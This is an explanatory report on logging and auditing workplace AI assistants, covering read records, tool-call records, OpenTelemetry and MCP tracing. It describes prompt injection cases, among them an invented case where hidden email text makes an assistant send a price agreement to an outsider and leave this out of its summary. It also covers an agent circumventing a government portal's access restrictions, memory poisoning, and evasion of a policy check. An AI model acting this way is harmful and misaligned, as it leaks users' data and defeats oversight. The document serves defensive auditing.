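# Security auditing of AI assistants at work: recording what they read and detecting abnormal forwarding

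## How workplace assistants read, act and send data, and what an audit must establish

Security auditing of AI assistants means using records to reconstruct what an assistant did with an organisation's information: which emails and files it read, what actions it took, and where the data went. An assistant is a product built on a language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text. It answers employees' questions and can read the organisation's mail, documents and business systems to do so. Some assistants, usually called agents, also take actions through other software, such as sending a message or changing a record, over several steps with little or no human input between them.

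Companies have kept logs of their staff and software for decades, but agents don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, compares the three. Conventional software follows a path its developers set in advance, and an employee can stop and ask when a task looks odd. An agent works at the speed of software, but it interprets new information as it arrives and chooses among its available tools. It may also continue where a person would have stopped.

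### One request from start to finish

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs functions for it, such as opening a mailbox, and returns the results. The harness may run on the employee's laptop, on the company's servers or on the provider's. OpenAI also describes hybrids in which a harness at the provider directs tools inside the company's network, so the records of a single task may be split between two organisations.

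Suppose an employee asks what day a delivery will arrive. The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call: standing instructions from the provider and the employer, the conversation so far, and the new question. Often the harness also runs a search and adds the matching emails or documents, which are called retrieved content.

The model then produces either an answer, which goes to the employee, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to run a named function with particular values, such as a mail search for the words "delivery date". The harness runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer or the harness reaches some limit. The delivery question might take two rounds, and a longer job might take dozens.

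Everything that shapes the model's output at a given step is either in its context at that step or learned in training. Almost every effect the assistant has on the outside world passes through a tool call, which the harness can record for an auditor. The exception is the answer itself, which may contain a link or image address that sends data out when the employee's software loads it.

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside services. The application the employee uses, called the host, creates a client for each connected service. Each client communicates with exactly one MCP server, the program that supplies the tools. A tool call is a short message. In an example from the announcement of the standard's current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the message contains a method ("tools/call"), a tool name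 ("search") and an argument (the query "otters").

Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server. This protects the employee's privacy, but it also means that the operator of a mail-sending server sees only the request to send a message, not what the assistant read beforehand. The reading and the sending appear together only at the host.

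A session is one continuous piece of work by an assistant for one user, including all its model calls and tool calls. Earlier versions of MCP had their own session identifier, which the server issued at the start and the client had to include in every later request. The version of 28 July 2026 removed it, and each request is now self-contained. This makes servers easier to run at scale, but auditors now need something other than the protocol to group a server's log entries by session.

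Traces can link the records of an assistant's steps. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source project for collecting such records. Its documentation page *Traces* defines a trace as the path of a request through an application, and spans as the units of work along that path. Each span carries its own identifier and that of its trace. For an assistant, the trace would cover the whole session or request, with one span for each model call, search and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still labeled as in development, provide standard names for these steps and an identifier for the conversation they belong to. The new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), published before the release, this lets one trace follow a tool call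 from the host through the MCP server to whatever that server calls in turn. The trace breaks at the first program that doesn't pass the identifiers along.

### Acting under the employee's name

An assistant that summarises an employee's mail needs access to that mailbox and no other. The simplest arrangement is to give it the employee's access. The employee signs in, and the harness receives a token, a string of characters that the mail and file systems accept in place of a password. The employee's existing limits then apply to the assistant too, so the company does not have to build a second set of permissions.

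When a mail system receives a valid token for an employee, it logs the action under that employee's name, no matter who or what presented the token. In an opinion piece on the agent incidents of 2026, Infosecurity Magazine noted that borrowed user tokens and shared service accounts make it difficult to attribute an action to an agent. OpenAI recommends that each agent have its own identity, separate from any employee's, with evidence linking the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect.

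An agent's separate identity doesn't show whether anyone wanted the action. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every system involved would allow the payment. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A record of permissions would show nothing wrong, so an auditor also needs to know what the employee had asked for.

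### Prompt injection and the three-part risk

An assistant may also act because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that models receive instructions and content as one long sequence and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, where the user tries to push a model past its rules.

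Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models. Willison points out that these systems don't behave identically every time, so a planted instruction may work on one run and fail on the next. An investigator who repeats a suspicious request and sees nothing wrong therefore can't rule out an attack in the original run. Only a record of that run can establish what happened.

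How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what else the assistant can do. Willison's "trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. When an assistant has all three, an outsider can write a message that makes it send them the private data. Email alone provides all three, because a mailbox holds private data, accepts messages from strangers and can send messages out. Researchers have found working examples in many commercial products. One is the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had already been fixed when Willison discussed it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

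Meta turned the same observation into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within one session. Meta's third property is slightly broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as sending data. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Under this rule, an email assistant must handle mail only from trusted senders, have no access to anything sensitive, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each option has drawbacks. An assistant that ignored mail from outside the company would be of little use to a purchasing department, and people do click through warnings without reading them, as Meta notes.

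It is hard to tell how often such attacks succeed against real companies. In a sponsored article in SC Media, a security vendor conceded that the best-known cases were still research demonstrations. The vendor also cited a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure covers only attempts on web pages, so it offers little guidance on how many attacks reach company mailboxes or succeed there.

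### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an office example. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Accountability, the goal, means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim, that there is no accountability without auditability, follows almost directly from these definitions. In practice, a system has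 to be auditable before an incident happens, because an auditor cannot add auditability afterwards.

Nian and colleagues distinguish testing before deployment from blocking during operation by what each can observe. A tester can examine the code and settings and try out attacks, but the behaviour in question has not happened yet. A live control checks each action just before it happens and can stop it, within the part of the system it covers. An auditor works afterwards from whatever evidence has survived in every system involved, and can neither prevent the action nor recover a detail that no program recorded. An audit is still needed alongside live blocking, because an action that the control allowed may turn out to be harmful. A control that inspects every action is also well placed to record it for the audit.

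So far, evidence only partly supports the framework. Nian and colleagues tested its components separately, using tools they built themselves, and did not fully audit a deployed system.

An audit can begin long after the incident it examines. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, got around them and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice on 10 September, twelve weeks later. An investigation that starts that late depends on what someone chose to log at the time of the incident.

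### What an audit has to answer

An audit of an assistant must establish what the assistant read, what it did, on whose authority it acted, where the data went, and whether the people involved knew.

The first four questions closely match current security advice. Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording what an agent consumed before it acted, because otherwise investigators can reconstruct its actions but not establish what influenced them. OpenAI's minimum list of things to collect includes the person who started the work, the agent and task, the relevant context, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. The result matters because a blocked attempt and a completed transfer can begin with the same tool call. The fourth question covers all forwarding, which means sending data the assistant has read to any recipient or address outside the place it came from, by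 any route. This includes email attachments and web addresses with a customer's name in them.

The question of whether the employee knew what the assistant would send gets less attention. A log can show that she clicked "approve", but the click is poor evidence that she understood what would leave the company. What she knew can distinguish a deliberate leak from a careless approval or an attack on someone who didn't know anything was being sent.

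### The supplier-email example

In this invented example, a purchasing employee at a manufacturer asks her assistant at 10:02 a.m. to summarise an email thread with a supplier. The thread has 12 messages, with a delivery schedule and a price agreement attached. The ninth message contains an instruction, in text her mail program does not display, for any assistant that reads it to send the price agreement to an address outside both companies.

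The assistant works with her token, and its settings let it send mail without asking her. Its first model call produces a tool call that fetches the 12 messages, and its second produces one that fetches the 2 attachments. The hidden instruction is now in the context, and at 10:03 the third model call produces a tool call that sends the price agreement to the outside address. The fourth produces the summary, which is accurate and well organised but does not mention the sending. She finds it useful and goes on with her morning. A full trace of the session would hold spans for four model calls and three tool calls.

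An ordinary mail log, which lists a mail server's deliveries, would hold one entry for the outgoing message, showing the time, her address as the sender, the outside address as the recipient, the size, and that delivery succeeded. Some systems would also record the name of the attachment or of the application that submitted the message, and the application's name would at least point to the assistant. The supplier's messages would have entries from the days they arrived, but nothing would connect them to the message sent at 10:03. The log would not record her request, the reading of the 12 messages and both attachments, the hidden text in the ninth message, the tool call that sent the email, or whether she knew about it. Anyone who saw only the entry for the outgoing message would probably conclude that she had emailed the price agreement to an outsider herself.

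## Recording what the model reads

The read record is the part of an assistant's log that shows which content the harness placed in the model's context, in which version and when. In the supplier-email example, the messages and attachments missing from the mail log belong in this record.

### Found, supplied, cited and influential sources

Suppose an employee asks about a delivery date and the harness runs a search that returns 50 emails and files. A permission check removes 10 that the employee isn't allowed to open, and a ranking step keeps the best 8 of the rest. The harness adds the text of those 8 to the context, but includes only the first pages of one long contract. The model's answer links to 3 of the 8.

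The 50 candidates are the found sources. The 8 whose text entered the context are the supplied sources, and the 3 in the answer are the cited sources. An unknown number are influential sources, meaning that they changed what the model wrote or did.

An investigator who has a log of only one set can easily mistake it for another. If the assistant leaked data, a log of found sources makes it look as though the model read 50 documents, and the company may warn 42 authors for no reason. A log of cited sources leaves out documents the model read but didn't cite, so the company may fail to warn their authors. The discussion of commercial products' logs below covers a 2025 flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log.

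*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured how much the sources a model cites can differ from those it is given. Hagar gave six models the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. On average, the three Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten, and the three GPT models between 2.6 and 3.1. A log of citations would therefore have missed about three in ten of the supplied sources for the Claude models and about seven in ten for the GPT models. In some trials, models also cited addresses that no search had returned, and Hagar repeated his analysis without those trials.

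Even the word "supplied" needs care. Each of Hagar's search results contained a title, an address and the first 40 words of the article, and a model received the rest only if it opened the page. A log that listed ten articles as read would overstate how much of most of them the model had received.

### Why no log can show influence directly

A log can record everything that went into a model call and everything that came out, but not which parts of the input influenced the output. Determining whether a document had an influence requires knowing what the model would have produced without it, and the log doesn't contain that output. The harness also can't record which documents the model used, because the model processes its whole context together and has no separate step for selecting them. Citations don't prove influence either, because the model generates them in the same way as the rest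 of its answer.

Repeated experiments can measure influence, at least on average. Hagar mainly tested whether an assistant's stored notes about a user, called memories, change the sources it cites. He compared nine short memories with a no-memory control over 3,000 trials, matching each memory trial to a control trial with the same model, question and order of results. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect. A log would not show this difference, because it would record each memory as supplied once, just before the question.

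An investigator could use the same method to rerun a suspicious session many times, with and without a particular email. This requires the full text of the original context and access to the same model. Providers sometimes change the model behind a name, so Hagar's software records both the model it requested and the one the provider reported. The result would still be a rate over many runs, and the original session could have been an exception.

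In some systems, a complete copy of the request doesn't include everything that affected the model. To save time, the servers that run models can keep intermediate results from text they have already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment with seven families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After the harness had cancelled a branch of work, leftover state on the server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session's state after a cancellation.

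### The fields of a read record

A read record needs an entry for each piece of content supplied to the model, whether an email, a file, a search result or a standing instruction.

| Field | What it holds | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Message identifier, file path or web address | Find the original |
| Version | Version number or time of last change | Separate the text the model read from later edits |
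| Content hash | A short fingerprint of the exact text supplied | Check whether a surviving copy is the right one |
| Position | The model calls that included the piece, and its place in each | See whether it was in the context before a given action |
| Truncation | The portion inserted, such as characters 1 to 30,000 of 52,000 | Rule out passages the model never received |
| Trust label | Who could have written it: employer, employee or outsider | Pick out possible prompt injections |
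| Producing call | The search or tool call that returned it | Connect it to the record of actions |
| Time | When it entered the context, by the harness's clock | Put events in order |

The harness should write these entries. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a model may misreport what it read, and that an attacker can plant false statements of origin in the content itself. In a test they describe, one planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that fetched it fixed this, because the harness can identify which call returned a text regardless of what the text contains.

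Their paper proposes a record for every point at which a harness moves content between the context, the session's history, long-term memory and the outside world. For an observation, which is content coming in from outside, they ask for its source, its hash, the call that produced it, and labels for how far to trust it and how sensitive it is. A screenshot needs a hash of the image and a list of the regions that software detected in it. When the harness assembles the context, it should also record hashes of the instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories it loads.

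Memory writes need their own fields because an assistant may save something today and act on it next month. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, stored the instructions hidden there, and later recalled them on other websites. A read record of the later session would show only that a memory had entered the context. The entry for the memory write has to hold the identifiers, hashes and labels of the pieces the memory came from, so that an auditor can trace it back to the product page. It should also record who or what wrote the memory, whether anything verified it, and how much authority its source had. The harness must keep the original text for as long as the memory exists.

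Shah and Kathrotia tested these records on 240 simulated runs, half with faults they had planted. With the full records, their software found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% without the fields that link pieces of content to each other, and to 10.8% with OpenTelemetry-style spans alone. They designed the faults and the record format together, so the high score is weak evidence of how well the software would work on real incidents. The fall to 48.3% is more informative, because it shows how much the tracing depended on those links.

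### Pointer, hash or full copy

A harness can record a piece of content by keeping a pointer to it, a hash of it, or a copy. A pointer is an identifier or address that leads back to the source. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from the content. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. Nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text.

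| What the log keeps | After someone edits the source | After someone deletes the source |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Leads to the new text, with no sign that it differs from what the model read | Shows only that the harness recorded an item under that identifier |
| Pointer and hash | Shows that the current text is different, but not what the old text was | Can confirm a copy found elsewhere, such as in a backup |
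| Full copy and hash | Shows what the model read | Shows what the model read |

A pointer is more reliable if it includes a version number and the source system keeps old versions. Shared document stores often keep them, but most web pages and many business databases don't. If a page was edited after the model read it, an investigator who follows a pointer without a version number can reach a false conclusion with some confidence, which is worse than finding nothing.

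Hashes can also cause a false alarm. A harness usually converts a formatted email or a PDF to plain text before inserting it, so the hash of the supplied text won't match the hash of the original file, even if nobody has changed the file. Recording both hashes avoids this confusion. A copy is evidence of what the model read only if the harness made it from the text it sent to the model. A copy fetched from the source an hour later may include edits made after the model read the text.

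When the model reads a screenshot, the harness must save the image itself, as Shah and Kathrotia note. The screen changes, so an auditor can't go back to it later to see what the model saw.

### Storing each piece once

Full copies appear to need a lot of storage mainly because each model call resends everything already in the context. If a session has ten model calls and the context grows by 20 KB each time, to 200 KB, saving the whole context before every call would take 20 + 40 + ... + 200 = 1,100 KB, although the session contained only 200 KB of different text.

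The harness can instead split the context into natural pieces, such as an email, an attachment or a tool description, and save each piece under its own hash unless the store already has it. The entry for a model call is an ordered list of these hashes, from which an auditor can rebuild the exact context. Splitting is essential because a hash of the whole context would change with every new message and never match a stored one.

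For a company with 20,000 such sessions a day, storing repeated copies would take 22 GB a day. Storing each piece once per session would take 4 GB a day before compression, or about 1 TB over 250 working days. The records that describe the pieces would add about 0.4 GB a day, assuming 40 pieces per session and the average of 524 bytes per record that Shah and Kathrotia measured. Sharing stored text across sessions saves more. If every session begins with the same 40 KB of instructions and tool descriptions, keeping one copy instead of 20,000 removes 0.8 GB from the daily total.

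The estimate covers only text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots for a thousand recorded steps takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, while text records that only point to their content take about half a megabyte. Full copies also collect private mail in one place, a drawback to consider when deciding how to protect the log.

### The OpenTelemetry retrieval span

OpenTelemetry's naming conventions include a span for retrieval, which was added in version 1.40 according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database vendor Greptime. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require this span to record the operation's name and, where applicable, the data source. The query text and the list of retrieved documents are opt-in, so software that follows the conventions leaves them out until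 someone turns them on. With the default settings, an auditor could learn that the assistant searched the mail index at 10:02, but not what it searched for or what it retrieved.

If the company turns the list on, each document in it should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. The conventions do not specify a version, a hash or a note of truncation. The list describes what the search returned, and the harness may then supply fewer documents to the model.

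The span for the next model call can include the supplied text itself under input messages, which are also opt-in. These messages must be in the order the model received them, but the logging software may filter or shorten them. If a logged contract stops on page 3, an investigator has to work out whether the harness cut it before the model read it or the logging software cut it afterwards. A read record should list these two kinds of truncation separately.

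Content can also reach the model without producing a retrieval span. In the supplier-email example, the messages and attachments come back as tool call results, which belong in a tool-execution span, again as an opt-in field. Someone who searched only for retrieval spans might conclude that the assistant had read nothing.

For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes of data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting references to it on the spans. Many companies save only a sample of their traces to limit costs, but the conventions say that the content should be uploaded whether or not the sample includes the trace, which suits an audit. The conventions do not yet define a common format for the references and have only a "TODO" note in its place. Each company therefore has to design its own format, which could use the content hash.

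*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on an AI gateway vendor's blog, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, alongside version 1.42.0 of the core conventions. The old address now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, saying that the project no longer maintains the page there. Wang adds that, as of 21 August 2026, the new repository still marked the conventions as in development and had no official release.

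A product's claim to support OpenTelemetry therefore means little without a version number. Under the transition rules, logging software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default. The retrieval span was added later, so this software may not produce any retrieval spans until someone changes that default.

### Capturing the complete context

Hagar built his experiment on TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), a framework he created. It runs on Pi, an open-source harness that lets researchers add code at fixed points, including just before each model call and just before a request is sent to the provider. The agent cannot access TRACE's logging code, which runs inside the harness.

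The framework saves the complete context before each model call and the request as the harness sends it. If the harness drops or rewrites something while preparing the request, the two copies will differ. TRACE also saves the system prompt (the standing instructions), every tool description and tool call, and any changes to files. It records how the harness selected each memory, turned it into text and inserted it, and whether anything modified it. A researcher can look up what the model received at any step instead of inferring it from the answer.

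TRACE is research software, and Hagar does not try to reproduce any commercial product. His trials were short, with one question in each session. The method carries over to a company that runs its own harness, because the company can record at the same points. A company that buys a finished assistant can't add code to the vendor's harness, so it gets only what the vendor chooses to log.

### Which findings about sources the saved records can support

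A log can contain all the relevant text and still fail to support a finding because a link between two entries is missing. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents carrying out tasks at a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. The agents were told to list, before each tool call, the inputs they were relying on, using short labels such as "in-3".

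From 96 candidate runs the researchers obtained 64 usable cases. Each concerned one value in one action, such as the account number in a transfer. They asked whether the value appeared in the user's own request, which earlier records from outside contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. Write H for the set of earlier records that contain the value, B for the labels the agent listed, and m for the table that matches labels to records. The answer to the question about citations is then

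J = H ∩ { m(b) : b in B },

meaning the records that contain the value and that the agent also cited.

In one case, the agent read a bill containing an account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3". An investigator can establish from the tool log alone that the number appeared in the bill before the transfer, but needs the table row that matches "in-3" to the bill to establish that the agent cited it. Without that row, the investigator could guess correctly that "in-3" was the bill but would have no evidence for it.

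Yun and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, act as investigators, with and without the table. In 28 of the 64 cases, the question about citations could not be answered without the table, so the correct response from a model without it was to say that it could not answer.

| Model | Table supplied | Supported findings | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were true |
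|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet's result without the table is the most troubling. It made 26 unsupported claims in 28 cases, and 22 of them were true, so someone who compared its answers with the complete record would have thought it a good investigator. It had no trouble reading the log, since it found every earlier appearance of the value in all 64 cases. Replacing the labels with random ones that gave no hint of order left Sonnet's count of unsupported claims at 26 and reduced Luna's from 21 to 14.

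An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 cases right, with or without the table, because it declined to answer whenever a row was missing. With the full table, the two models still gave between 12 and 16 wrong answers out of 64. For a lookup of this kind, a company should use the program.

Even with the table, the complete records tied the value to a cited source in only 24 of the 64 cases. In 18 cases the agent had left out its list of inputs, and in the other 22 no listed record contained the value. The question about the user's request had no answer in the runs that tested the table, because the researchers had withheld the request. An exported log should therefore include the request, the tool calls and results in order, the agent's stated sources and the table of labels.

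All the cases came from one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the study does not show how often real logs lack them. Office assistants face a similar problem, since a footnote "[3]" in an answer identifies a document only while someone still has that session's numbering. Yun and colleagues also stress that even a fully supported citation establishes only what the agent stated, and the agent may have relied on something else.

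### The read record of the supplier-email example

A read record of the invented session could look like this, with the hashes shortened. Each piece stays in the context for all later model calls.

| First model call | Time | Content | Source | Amount supplied | Trust label | Producing call | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:04 | Standing instructions | Assistant settings, version 14 | All | Employer | None | 3f9a |
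| 1 | 10:02:04 | Request for a summary | Chat window | All | Employee | None | b27c |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | Messages 1 to 8 | Her mailbox, 8 identifiers | All | By sender | Tool call 1 | 8 hashes |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | Message 9 | Her mailbox, 1 identifier | All, with the hidden text | Outsider | Tool call 1 | e41d |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | Messages 10 to 12 | Her mailbox, 3 identifiers | All | By sender | Tool call 1 | 3 hashes |
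| 3 | 10:02:38 | Delivery schedule | Attachment, version of 2 March | All | Outsider | Tool call 2 | 90b6 |
| 3 | 10:02:38 | Price agreement | Attachment, version of 9 March | First 30,000 of 52,000 characters | Outsider | Tool call 2 | c5f2 |
| 4 | 10:03:05 | Confirmation of sending | Mail tool | All | Employer | Tool call 3 | 17ae |

An investigator who followed the pointer to message 9 and opened it in the employee's mail program would see an ordinary note about delivery, because the program does not display the hidden text. The matching hash would show that nobody had changed the message. The hidden instruction would be visible only in the stored copy of the text supplied to the model. If the summary cited only messages 3 and 11 and the delivery schedule, a log of citations would omit both message 9 and the price agreement.

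The investigator can search the copies for the address that received the price agreement. Before the agreement was sent, the address appeared only in message 9, which entered the context before the third model call. It was not in the employee's request. These findings depend only on the recorded text and its order, so they hold even if the model's output misreports its sources.

The truncation entry shows that the model could have read at most the first 30,000 characters of the price agreement. The whole file could still have left the company, since a mail tool can attach a file by its identifier.

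The investigator can strongly infer, but not yet confirm, that message 9 caused the model to send the file. To test this, the investigator could rebuild the context from the stored pieces and repeat the third model call 50 times with message 9 and 50 times without it, using a mail tool that only simulates sending. If the model tried to send the file in 40 of the runs with message 9 and in none of the runs without it, that would be very strong evidence that the message was the cause.

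## Recording tool calls, approvals and identities

The action record is the part of the log that shows which tool calls the model requested, what happened to each request, and under whose name the harness acted. In the supplier-email example, it has to account for the email sent at 10:03.

### The events of one tool call

Suppose an agent in a sales department needs to email a customer a quotation. The model outputs a request to call the mail-sending function with a recipient, text and an attachment. Nothing has happened outside the harness yet. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agent security, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that software should treat a model's output as a proposal and pass it through fixed policy checks before anything runs. A log with one line per tool call can't show where the proposal and the action differed, so each stage from proposal to action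 needs its own entry.

The request entry holds the tool's name, the full arguments, the time, the model call that produced the request, and an identifier for the tool call. Every later entry about that tool call repeats the identifier.

The log next records the policy decision, in which a program compares the call with the company's rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The entry should include which version of the rule the program applied, because an administrator may rewrite the rule before anyone investigates.

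If a person has to approve the call, the log entry needs to include their name, their answer, the time, and exactly what was on their screen. A click under "Send quotation?" is much weaker evidence of informed approval than a click under a preview with the full text and the recipient's address. A hash of the call's arguments, taken at approval, lets an auditor check that the harness ran the version the person approved.

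The execution entry records the arguments the tool received and the credential it used. These arguments can differ from those requested if the harness filled in a default or the approver edited the draft. The result entry records the error or confirmation returned, ideally with the receiving system's identifier for the message.

If a request to the mail server times out after 30 seconds, the email may still have gone out, and a retry by the harness may send it twice. Each attempt therefore needs its own numbered entry under the original request.

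The log should also include an entry for a stage that didn't happen, such as "approval not required". Nian and colleagues note that their coverage measure can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that no program recorded. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each stage, but they leave the problem open.

### How a blocked attempt changes the reading of a later success

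Nian and colleagues return to their example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. This time the log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version. An auditor who sees only that the agent read the records and sent an email can't tell whether it completed the task normally or got around the policy.

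Suppose the check blocked the quotation because the attached file also contained another customer's prices. The agent might then comply by removing those prices before trying again, or get around the control by pasting them into the body of the message, which the check didn't cover. The mail log would show one successful email in both cases. An auditor can distinguish them only by comparing the arguments of both attempts, so the entry for a blocked call must be as complete as the entry for a successful one.

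The approval also means less if the manager saw only the second draft, because they then had no reason to look for the prices in it. The approval screen should have shown that a check had blocked an earlier draft, and the log should record whether the screen showed this.

A retry doesn't prove that the model intended anything, malicious or otherwise. The harness adds the error message to the context, and the model generates another request from it, much as it would after a misspelled file name.

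### Two schemas for the same call

OpenTelemetry's conventions include a span for executing a tool. In the version published before the conventions moved to a new repository, this span must hold the operation's name and, if the call failed, the error type. The tool's name, description and type are recommended, as is the call identifier. The arguments and result are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

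In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a function called get_weather, the application runs it, and a second model call turns the result into an answer. With content capture off, the trace shows that get_weather ran, but not for which city. Similarly, a mail tool's trace would show that an email was sent, but not to whom.

With content capture on, "Paris" appears in the output of the first model call and "rainy, 57°F" in the input of the second, but the example's tool span still contains neither. An auditor has to connect the three records through the call identifier, which appears in all of them. The identifier is a safer link than the spans' positions in the trace, because those positions depend on how the developer wrote the application.

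The span has no field for a policy decision or an approval. It describes a tool's execution, so a blocked call, which never executes, may leave no tool span. The only record of the call could then be the model's output message, which is also opt-in.

Automatic logging doesn't cover every tool, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that their own code runs. OpenTelemetry added separate conventions for MCP calls in version 1.39, according to Greptime (2026). The same call may leave both an MCP span and a tool span, so an auditor who counts spans could count one email twice.

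Chen and colleagues fill different gaps with an example policy rule for a tool that reads and writes files. Every decision under the rule produces an audit event containing a hash of a capability token, which grants access to certain files for a limited time.

| Information | OpenTelemetry tool span | Event in Chen and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Name, recommended | Name and server |
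| Link to the model's work | Call identifier, if available | Identifier of the step in the agent's plan |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Absent |
| Policy decision | Absent | Allow, deny or escalate |
| Approver and answer | Absent | Absent |
| Authority for the call | Absent | Hash of the capability token |
| Result | Opt-in | Absent |

The rule requires the user's approval within 30 seconds before a file larger than 10 MB is written, and treats silence as refusal. The event for such a call contains only "escalate", so an auditor couldn't tell whether the user agreed, refused or didn't respond. Since the event also omits the file path, a denied attempt to read a password file would look like any other denied read. Chen and colleagues present the rule as an illustration, and nobody has tested it in production. Even combined, the two schemas have no field for the approver's answer, so a company has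 to add one itself.

Complete log entries can still be useless if nothing links them. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a coding agent summarises bug reports, one of which contains a hidden instruction. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. Each call looks normal in the log, and nothing connects the file the agent read to the web request it sent, so the theft goes unnoticed for days. Chen and colleagues recommend records that link each tool's inputs, outputs and effects to a step in the agent's plan.

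### Four places to capture a call

A company can record tool calls in the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system of the machine where the agent runs, or at the service that receives the call.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The employee's request, the context, the model's proposed call, approvals, attempts it blocked | What a tool does internally; agents that run in another harness |
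| Gateway | Calls from every connected agent, with arguments, decisions and results | Calls that take another route; usually the employee's request and the rest of the context |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | The purpose of an action; the content of encrypted traffic; anything on a provider's machines |
| Receiving service | What took effect, such as a message accepted or a record changed | Blocked attempts, the context, and often the agent's identity |

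The harness is the best single place to record an assistant's activity, because it is the only place where what the assistant reads and what it does appear together. But it records a tool call as the model made it, which can leave out what the called program does. If the call is "run report.py", the harness logs the command and whatever the script prints, but the operating system can also log that the script opened 40 files and connected to an outside address.

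A gateway suits a company with many agents from different makers. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their group's own gateway, which intercepts calls from 14 agent frameworks before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a reviewer, and logs the arguments, output, time and decision. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so Aegis may do less well against attackers who know how it works. For an audit, Aegis's detailed record of each call matters more than its test score.

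The receiving service's log is the best record of what took effect, and it exists even if the agent bypassed the gateway. If the harness logged one email and the mail server logged two, the second may come from a retry after a timeout or from a route that nobody was monitoring. To compare the logs, an auditor needs a value that appears in both. The mail tool can write the call identifier into a message header, or the harness can save the message identifier that the server returns.

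The harness log and the receiving services' logs cover most of what an auditor needs for an assistant that only uses mail and files. If an agent can run arbitrary code, the auditor also needs operating-system records.

### Linking the employee, the agent, the tool and the credential

Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the user to the agent, its skill (a packaged set of instructions or code), the tool and then the service, sometimes with an approver in between. The service can usually identify only the credential, so auditors have to get the rest of the chain from other records.

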